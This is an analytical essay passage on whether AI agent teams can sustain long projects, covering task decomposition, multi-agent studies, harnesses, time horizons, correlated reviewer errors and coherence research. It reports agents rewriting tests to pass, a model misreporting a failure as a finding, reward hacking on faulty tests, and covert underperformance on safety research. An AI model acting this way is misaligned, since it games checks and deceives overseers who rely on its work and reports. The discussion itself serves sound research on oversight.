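Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a task about as finely as possible. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) but failed almost completely with more.

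The researchers gave each move to a separate call to a small, cheap model. Each call received the rules, a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned one move and the new position, and the next call started from there. To catch errors, the researchers asked for each move several times and accepted the first answer that led every other answer by $k$ votes.

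To see how well this works, suppose the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. If the right answer wins, there were some number $a$ of wrong votes and $a+k$ right ones. Reversing every vote in that sequence would make the wrong answer win. The original sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the reversed one, whatever $a$ is, so the right answer wins with probability

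$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

If the model is right 99 percent of the time, the chance of accepting a wrong move is therefore one in $99^k+1$.

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

At this accuracy a vote usually takes $k$ calls and rarely many more, so going from $k=3$ to $k=4$ adds only about a third more calls. The model in the experiment was more accurate, making roughly one error in a thousand on answers of ordinary length. At that rate, $k=3$ gives a 99.9 percent chance of a perfect run. The experiment used $k=3$, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

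Dividing the task so finely makes voting affordable. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two answers would match only if all 1,000 moves did. By the researchers' formula, calls that long would multiply the cost by more than 10,000 at 99 percent accuracy.

Like human review, voting doesn't help with shared errors. If the model were right only 40 percent of the time on one particular move, a vote with $k=3$ would produce the wrong answer 77 percent of the time, and a larger $k$ would make this worse. A single such move among a million would probably ruin the run. Meyerson and colleagues found a few moves that were unusually hard for no obvious reason, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. They threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these suggested the model's reasoning had gone wrong. When they repaired badly formatted answers instead, the first two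 votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain.

The result is good evidence that a worker can contribute to a long task without having the long-run goal. No call required planning beyond its own move, yet together the calls reached an outcome that the researchers had specified in advance. Gode and Sunder's random bidders never had to do that. The work kept going because a program made each next call and the prompt contained a strategy.

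But the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *insight*, finding a way to solve the problem, from *execution*, carrying it out, and they tested only execution. Nothing unexpected happens in the puzzle, so the plan never needs revision. The run therefore wasn't a long project as defined here, even though it had many steps. In preliminary work on multiplying large numbers, the researchers had models divide the task themselves, and they call the results promising. But multiplication has well-known methods, so these results are little evidence of how well a model would divide up the design of a pump.

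### Teams on tasks that do and do not divide

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on tasks that leave more for the agents to work out. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total computation.

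There were four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked alone and a final step merged their results. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated, and the fourth had both a coordinator and some debate. The table compares single agents with teams that had a coordinator but no debate.

| Task | Single agent | Team with coordinator | Relative change |
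|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50% |

On the financial task, one agent could read a company's regulatory filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to search these sources one after another and did not examine any of them in depth.

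In the planning task, agents crafted objects in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one search and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up computation the team needed for the work. Teams whose agents worked independently did worst, with a success rate of 17 percent, a relative drop of 70 percent from the single agent's.

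This suggests that adding agents may not be enough to finish a long project, which has many dependent steps and so resembles the planning task more than the financial one. Real projects usually contain both kinds of work, so a sensible manager would divide only the parts that can proceed separately.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents starts to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for the others to fix, but coordinating the agents still takes effort. Similarly, checklists seem to help people most where staff have been skipping important steps.

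The threshold is only a rough guide. On the office tasks, single agents succeeded 63 percent of the time, and teams that debated still did 6 percent better. On the command-line tasks, single agents succeeded much less than 45 percent of the time, and adding a coordinator made results worse. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakens when the researchers account for having only six sets of tasks.

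Central checking limited the spread of errors. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, relative to a single agent. They put it at 17.2 when the agents in a team worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked them. But the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent did.

On the web research task, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator, for all three companies' models. Judging by the heavyweight managers in the car industry, one might have expected the coordinator to matter more. Someone who runs a team of AI agents may therefore do better to spend money on the workers than on the coordinator, at least on tasks this short.

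The tasks were also very short. Agents used an average of 4,800 tokens (pieces of words) per trial, and a single agent took about seven turns. A project of several weeks would not fit in one agent's working memory, so some division of the work might be unavoidable. The fixed budget also favored single agents, because every message between agents used up part of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with several assistants beat a single agent by 90 percent on its own research test, but these teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

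### How agent teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, is the best-known catalog of such failures. Human experts read 150 records of agent teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. The researchers then built a dataset of more than 1,600 labeled records from seven systems.

They sorted the failures into three groups. Some come from the system's design, as when an agent ignores its role, repeats a finished step or doesn't know when to stop. Others arise between agents. In one case, an agent knew that a login required a phone number as the username but didn't tell the agent trying to log in, which never asked. The third group consists of failures to check the work properly. One team's reviewer approved a chess program after confirming that the code would run, without testing whether it followed the rules of chess.

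Most of these failures also happen in hospitals. The login failure is a bad handoff, and the chess reviewer completed a form without checking anything. This supports the comparison between AI agents and people, since both seem to fail in much the same ways when organized similarly.

Better structure can limit the damage faulty agents do. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who planted faulty agents in teams. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in teams with a hierarchy and by 10.5 and 23.7 percent in two other arrangements. Letting agents challenge each other and adding an inspector corrected up to 96 percent of the errors the faulty agents made.

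Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe a much larger team, with more than 50 specialized agents. Some plan, some carry out the work, and critics check it against standards fixed in advance. If a critic vetoes a result, the team has to try again before the user sees anything. The designers give the agents a common goal but opposing incentives, so that planners push for completeness, workers for practicality and critics for correctness. They also recommend using models from several companies, which should share fewer blind spots.

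In 522 sessions with real users, the system caught over 90 percent of errors before they reached the user and added 38.6 percent to the cost. That catch rate is close to the nine in ten assumed for the reviewer in the 200-step project example. But everyone who wrote the paper works for Isotopes AI, which builds this kind of system, and nobody outside the company has repeated the test. The catch rate also depends on how the company counts errors that neither the system's critics nor its users notice.

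The researchers use "coherence" in the paper's title to mean a result that every rival accepts. The pump managers who set a limit for each goal could reach a coherent design in much the same way. If the 90 percent figure holds up, it is a small piece of evidence that agents with conflicting aims can produce consistent work. However, the sessions were requests for data analysis and did not involve weeks of changing plans.

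### Notes for the next shift

The experiments most like long projects come mostly from AI developers, who let agents work for hours or days on large pieces of software. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a long run consists of many sessions. Without a saved record, each session begins with no memory of the last. In *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025), Anthropic compares this to a project staffed by engineers who work in shifts and arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift.

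Anthropic asked its agent to build a copy of a chat website, and the agent failed in two ways. Sometimes it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the site worked, and declare the job done.

The company's solution was a harness, the software around an agent that supplies its instructions, notes, tools, tests and limits. The first session wrote a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and set up a progress file. Every later session followed the same routine:

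1. Read the progress notes and the record of recent changes.
2. Start the site and check that the basic functions still work.
3. Choose one unfinished feature and build it.
4. Test it in a browser, as a user would.
5. Save the work and update the notes.

Each part of the routine has a human equivalent. The notes serve as a handoff, and the feature list keeps a worker from deciding too early that the project is finished. The rule of one feature at a time resembles the Ghanaian fund's requirement that districts finish old schools before starting new ones. Anthropic also told the agent firmly not to delete or rewrite tests, since an agent could otherwise make an unfinished feature pass by changing its tests. The company says the harness helped a great deal but does not report success rates with and without it.

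A larger run tested whether many agents can share such work. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They worked for about two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux operating system. No agent acted as manager. Each one claimed a task by writing a short file, so that the others would choose something else.

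This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same error, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini had to divide the task himself. He let an existing compiler handle most of the Linux files, so that each agent could look for errors in a different part.

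Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had more trouble with a team of equals. Its January 2026 report described agents that coordinated through a shared file and locked tasks while working on them. They held the locks for too long, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The company then separated planners, who created tasks, from workers, who did them, and had a judge decide at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Agents arranged this way worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code, though that figure measures effort and is little evidence of the browser's quality. Cursor also tried a separate quality control role but dropped it because it created more delays than it prevented.

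These runs come much closer than the Hanoi puzzle to addressing Soares's point about obstacles. The agents ran into errors that nobody had listed in advance, worked on them and returned to the goal. But a person chose the goal, and in Carlini's case also wrote many of the tests and changed the setup when the agents got stuck. Companies are also more likely to publish their successes than their failures, so the reports cannot show how often such runs succeed.

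### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, provides the most widely used measure. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which is to fit a curve that predicts success from the human time. In its simplest form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

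$$\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one half.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They also report that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, in about nine months.

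A horizon of 27 hours is still some way from reliable work on long projects. It means that an agent succeeds on only half the tasks of that length, while local governments in Ghana finished two thirds of their small public buildings. If an agent's chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour, it would complete a 160-hour task less than 2 percent of the time. Agents may do better, because they can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

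The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's figures in a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the newest figure, the true horizon could be between 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026) adds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples of time are not equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

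AI performance on real work may lag well behind extrapolations from METR's results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared those extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's.

The kind of task may explain part of the gap. Developers can easily check whether a program passes its tests, and they can train models on such tasks automatically. METR's update also included tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

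The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders checked the output against the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six models tested met the full standard on any task.

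The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In October, one model set too low a limit on answer length in a pilot experiment, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor would probably have caught this quickly by asking why so many answers were missing. In November, models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with those habits reviews its own work poorly, even with a good checklist.

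The finding that no model met the standard on any task partly reflects how the tasks were selected. Epoch AI had removed one task, making a basic chart, because a model could already do it acceptably most of the time. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the remaining ones will always look hard. The tasks are also pieces of ordinary work rather than projects of several weeks, so a low score mainly shows a lack of skill at individual tasks, which organizational structure can only partly make up for.

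### Better structure or better models?

Stronger models and better ways of organizing agents have both helped, but most of the recent growth in the length of tasks seems to come from stronger models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes two Claude models, released two and a half months apart, with time horizons of about 5 and 12 hours. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but no new way of organizing agents appeared in those months that could explain such a large jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of progress sped up around the time developers released the first reasoning models, in 2024, which differ from earlier models mainly in their training.

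In February 2026, METR also made a more direct comparison by running models in Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, and in its own simpler harnesses. Neither company's harness clearly increased the time horizon. But most of METR's tasks at the time were short enough for one session, so the test provides little evidence about progress notes and other techniques for work that spans many sessions.

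Carlini's compiler needed both a better model and a good structure for the work. Earlier Claude models could barely produce a working compiler, and a version released a few months before the newest could build one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. The newest model built one that could, but only with good tests and a way to divide the work. The Hanoi experiment shows the effect of structure most clearly, since a small model solved a puzzle that much stronger models had failed to solve. It worked because somebody already knew how to break the puzzle into steps.

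Some structure becomes unnecessary as models improve. Gao and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that the benefits of teams shrink as models get better and that a single leading model often beats a team. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness with a planner, a builder and an evaluator. In one test, a single agent built a program for making video games in 20 minutes for $9, but the games did not work. The full harness took six hours and cost $200, and its games were playable. When a stronger model came out, Anthropic removed the part of the harness that split the work into short stages, and the builder still stayed on course for more than two hours. The evaluator remained useful, mainly on tasks at the edge of what the model could do alone.

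This complicates the fourth premise. In the Hanoi puzzle, everything that kept the work on course was outside the model, where people could rewrite it. A stronger model that needs fewer stages and reminders must be keeping itself on course more, so it supplies more of the project-level consistency that Soares's argument requires. Its preferences still need not be unified, just as a site manager can persist with one hospital project without having unified preferences. None of these experiments measured preferences, so they don't show whether an agent that can stay on course for two weeks also chooses consistently in its other work.

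## Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

AI agents can work with task lists, reviewers and handoff notes, but these may help people for reasons that don't apply to a model. Several such differences matter, contrary to the fourth premise of the argument from human professionals, though not all of them weaken the argument. The difference in training matters most for the strong conclusion, that AI built for long work will not tend towards unified preferences.

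### A fine for a worker who draws no wage

The threat of a fine can get an engineer to write her test report on Friday even if she doesn't care about the report, but only if she cares about money. Employees bring lasting interests in pay, reputation and staying out of trouble to every job, and much of the structure that organizations put around them relies on those interests.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares for-profit firms with systems of AI agents. Incentives in a firm come from contracts, how visible a person's work is, and the balance of risk and reward, whereas those in an agent system come from a reward function, a rule developers specify for scoring behavior.

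A reward function acts mostly during training, when it makes high-scoring behavior more likely in future. Training is usually over by the time an agent is designing a pump. A client can write in the prompt that the agent will be fined $500 for a late report, but the agent has no money to lose, so the warning will affect its work only if training has disposed it to respond to such warnings. In this respect the agent is more like an employee with good habits than one who fears a fine.

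Other devices don't depend on such fear. A handoff note supplies information, and a vote among several answers filters out many wrong ones. Software can also enforce some rules more strictly than a client can. If the harness blocks changes to a drawing after week two, the agent cannot switch designs, whatever it prefers. A human engineer could still redraw the bracket at home and argue for the change on Monday.

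AI agents lack the motives that fines, bonuses and funding rules depend on, which weakens the comparison for those tools but much less for checklists and frozen designs. The gap is larger if employees' own wants are what keep a firm working as a unit, since it is unclear what would replace those wants in a model.

Background motives also restrain people. An engineer who wants to keep her license will not forge a test result to finish a pump on time. A model trained to finish projects and little else might lack that restraint, so developers would have to instill it through training or use external controls to prevent the forgery.

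### Reviewers who make the worker's mistakes

Copies of one model have the same training, so a copy reviewing another's work may miss the same mistakes the other makes. In the 200-step project, this overlap removed much of the benefit of review.

Some of this overlap would occur with any two reviewers, because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose one question in ten is hard, and a model errs on 50 percent of the hard questions and 1 percent of the rest. It errs on 5.9 percent of questions overall. Two copies of the model will both be wrong on about 2.5 percent of questions, about seven times the 0.35 percent expected if their errors were unrelated.

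*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) uses experiments with the cooperative card game Hanabi to separate the errors that copies of a model share because a decision is hard from those they share because they are copies. Difficulty alone would make copies err together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. Two small models showed no further overlap. Copies of the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 erred together 1.66 times as often as difficulty predicted, and this excess was larger for more accurate models. Only the excess is specific to copies, since human reviewers also share errors on hard cases, as did programmers who wrote separate versions of the same program.

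Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

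In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

These percentages describe how similar the two models' answers are when both are wrong. The formula for the 200-step project instead uses the share of the worker's errors that the reviewer would also make. Experiments on review come closer to measuring that share.

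*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors between them. One such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7 percent. At those rates, the 200-step project would succeed about 32 percent of the time with the first pair and 42 percent with the second. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

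In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied both the model that wrote the program and the model that reviewed it on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read and rewrite the program but not run it. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
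| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Codex repaired 21 failed programs and broke 6 good ones when it reviewed its own work, but repaired 3 and broke 13 when it reviewed Claude's. The 200-step formula leaves out this harm because it assumes that a reviewer never spoils a correct step. A separate reviewer can be worse than none if it is less competent than the worker and can overrule it.

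Using one model throughout has an advantage too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that teams built from one model have fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but more often fail to recover from mistakes.

Shared errors are a serious problem for the fourth premise wherever one AI agent checks another's work, but unified preferences would not solve it. Two copies of an agent with the same perfectly consistent preferences could still both use the wrong formula for the strength of a bracket, and a load test would do more to catch that error.

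### Long tasks and short memories

An engineer who has spent six months working on a pump remembers why she rejected the first casing, while an AI agent starting a new session may have only a line in its notes about such a decision, or no record of it. If people learn as a project goes on and agents mostly don't, people's success rate should fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that AI agents' results in METR's data roughly fit a constant risk of failure for every minute a task would take a person. At that constant risk, an agent with an even chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. People did better than this rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of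 about 0.4 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. With $h$ again standing for the time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

With $\kappa=1$, this is Ord's constant risk. With a lower $\kappa$, success falls more slowly beyond $h$, but failures are more common on short tasks. Hamilton estimated a $\kappa$ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The table shows what these values imply for workers with the same $h$.

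| | One eighth of $h$ | $h$ | Eight times $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk ($\kappa=1$) | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| AI agent ($\kappa=0.6$) | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| People ($\kappa=0.37$) | 73% | 50% | 22% |

After seeing this analysis, Ord gave up the constant-risk model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task, though a gap between agents and people remains. Newer models failed less at every task length, but their $\kappa$ stayed about the same. Hamilton warns that the data are limited, and METR's own curve fits about as well.

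However, the decline may not be real. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its risk of failure is constant within each task, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. The agent will complete about 71 percent of one-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, that rate would imply that it completes 6 percent of eight-hour tasks. It will instead complete 25 percent, nearly all of them easy. The risk therefore appears to fall over the course of a task, even though it is constant within each one.

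Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of this kind can show whether risk changes during a task, however much data goes into it. Repeated attempts at the same task can help. If the risk within each task is constant, the chance that two separate one-hour attempts both succeed should equal the chance that a single two-hour attempt succeeds, which is 55 percent in the example. If the chance for the two short attempts is higher, the second hour must be riskier than a fresh first hour.

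Zhao ran a version of this test on METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five leading models in the older of two datasets, the results suggested a rising risk, as expected if early mistakes caused later ones. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If long tasks are harder for AI in ways that human time doesn't capture, the test would show the same rise in risk.

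The human curve has a similar weakness. Ord pointed out in 2025 that it combines people of different ability, and the most able people would account for most of the successes on long tasks even if nobody learned anything during the task. People's success seems to fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer, which counts against treating the two as equivalent. But nobody has shown that memory is the reason.

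Notes also have an advantage over memory. A supervisor can read an agent's notes and correct a false assumption, and a hundred new agents can start from the corrected version. When an experienced plant manager leaves, much of what she knows goes with her.

### Rewards for a finished pump

A pump maker can hire, pay and dismiss an engineer, but it cannot reshape her character based on which pumps she finishes. An AI developer can come much closer to doing this with a model. It can have the model attempt thousands of projects, reward the completed ones, and adjust the model each time to make the behavior that led to success more likely.

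Whether a model learns to persist on its own depends partly on what the developer rewards. If a reviewer scores each hour of work, only the reviewer may need to keep the goal of a working pump in mind. If the reward comes only when the pump works, training also favors whatever brings the model back to the task after a failed test. The model can then learn the persistence that once came from a manager's reminders. A stronger model needing fewer stages in its harness may be an early sign of this, although better skill could have the same effect.

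Training on many projects does not have to produce unified preferences. A model rewarded for work on pumps in one task and tax software in another could learn to pursue whatever project is described in its prompt. It would then have project-level consistency, and a manager could still redirect it by changing the prompt.

But the same training could teach a model to pursue the reward itself. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training projects have a faulty final test that a model can pass only by cheating. A model that always tries to pass the test can collect up to 200 rewards that a model trying to build a good pump will miss. On the other 9,800 projects, the two may behave identically. The cheating model comes closer to having a single aim across all tasks, and training would slightly favor it. This is a version of Christiano's worry about reward, and it depends on how many faulty tests the developer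 leaves in.

It is unclear how easily training can make a model pursue any goal steadily. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their reliability in getting there. But this was a toy problem, and the models learned by copying individual steps rather than by being rewarded for reaching the lowest point.

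*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, points out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve very difficult problems over long periods. Even if it is difficult to train a system to pursue a goal steadily, the companies have strong reasons to keep trying.

The weak conclusion still holds despite these differences, since a model trained to persist with any project it is given would not need unified preferences. The strong conclusion is less secure, because the human record contains little evidence about what happens when someone repeatedly reshapes workers to finish projects. Firms select and promote people who finish their projects, but they can't make thousands of small changes to the same person's mind.

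### Forty-eight drawings a day

Suppose a draftsman produces one drawing a day and his supervisor takes an hour to check it. An AI agent that produces a drawing every ten minutes makes 48 in an eight-hour day, and checking them all would take six supervisors. If the firm keeps only one, she can check one drawing in six. In the 200-step project, where the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, checking only one step in six would lower the chance of success from 82 to 18 percent.

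The firm could use AI reviewers instead, but they also take time and money. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, having Claude review its own programs raised the cost per problem from 23 to 39 cents and the time from 86 to 136 seconds, without changing the pass rate. A company with those results would reasonably drop the review. Cursor dropped its quality control role for a similar reason.

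Decisions like these are riskier on a long project. Tests reveal a failure in a programming problem within seconds, while a bad choice of casing may not cause trouble for weeks. Managers will see every day how much time review takes, but they will see its benefit only occasionally.

Cost makes agents less likely to have the structure people have, but it doesn't refute the fourth premise, which is that they can have it. Cost also gives companies another reason to want models that stay on course without supervision. None of the studies here measured how often companies remove human checks as agents get faster, so the size of this effect is unknown.

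### Reluctant workers

Employees who dislike an assignment sometimes do it slowly or badly and don't say why. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

So an agent's preferences can affect its work even when it has clear instructions and the skill to follow them. This weakens the third and fourth premises somewhat, because competence and structure may not be enough if the worker is unwilling. But an agent can be reluctant to do one kind of work and still have many inconsistent preferences about other things, so its reluctance is not evidence of unified preferences.

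An objection to a project could be a bigger problem among copies of an AI model than among people. If three of a firm's hundred engineers object, the others can still do the work and may notice that something is wrong. A hundred copies of one model could all have the same objection, including the copies that review the work.

### The hot mess survey

If models became less consistent as they became more capable, the pressures from training and cost might never give them unified preferences. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. To test this, he asked 14 scientists he knew for help. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organizations and machine learning models. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, which included how well a single fixed utility function explained each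 entity's behavior.

The raters tended to judge smarter living creatures less coherent than other living creatures, and they showed the same tendency with organizations and models. A commenter on the forum post about the later "Hot Mess" paper gave the example of Google, which is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, but probably less coherent.

The survey measured impressions, and the raters disagreed widely about which entities were coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot and noted that people may find the aims of smarter creatures harder to understand. For example, a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but do many more things that puzzle an observer.

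A less coherent agent can also achieve more if it is more capable. Sohl-Dickstein suggests treating effectiveness as roughly an agent's total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If ability doubles while that share falls from 80 to 60 percent, effectiveness rises by half. Large firms may be in this position, which would fit the weak conclusion well, but the survey didn't measure what anyone had accomplished.

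### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

The study by Hägele and colleagues tried to measure coherence directly, by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Suppose a bracket should be 10 mm thick. One model draws it at 12 mm every time, so its bias is 2, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error, which is bias squared plus variance, is 4. Another model draws it at 8 mm half the time and 12 mm the other half. Its average is correct, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 4 and its mean squared error is also 4. Hägele and colleagues define *error incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

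Researchers tested several leading models from mid-2025 on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors varied between attempts. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had much higher error incoherence, although their accuracy was similar.

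As models grew larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the variable share of error stayed the same or rose. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent. They still expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

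According to the critical forum post, this expectation doesn't follow. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error incoherence of almost 1, yet it would hardly ever miss its target. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply under the post, someone who worked on the study agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". They also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety.

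The objection is right about goals. Suppose an agent delivers a working pump in 99 of 100 attempts and fails once because of a random slip. By Soares's definition it wanted the pump, because it brought about the same outcome almost every time. Yet nearly all its error may be variance, so its errors would still count as incoherent under the measure.

The study is more useful as evidence about reliability. If long runs fail in different ways each time, combining several attempts should help, and averaging the model's answers did reduce the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. This supports improving reliability through structure rather than by changing the model's preferences. But averaging can't correct an order for the wrong casing once an agent has placed it, so this remedy suits calculations and drafts better than actions in the world.

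### Fewer cycles in larger models

More direct evidence on preferences points the other way. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then checked whether the choices among sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, like the preferences of the engineer with three bracket designs.

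A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight ways to settle three pairwise choices are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent. Larger models also expressed firmer preferences and answered more consistently when the researchers presented the same choice in different ways.

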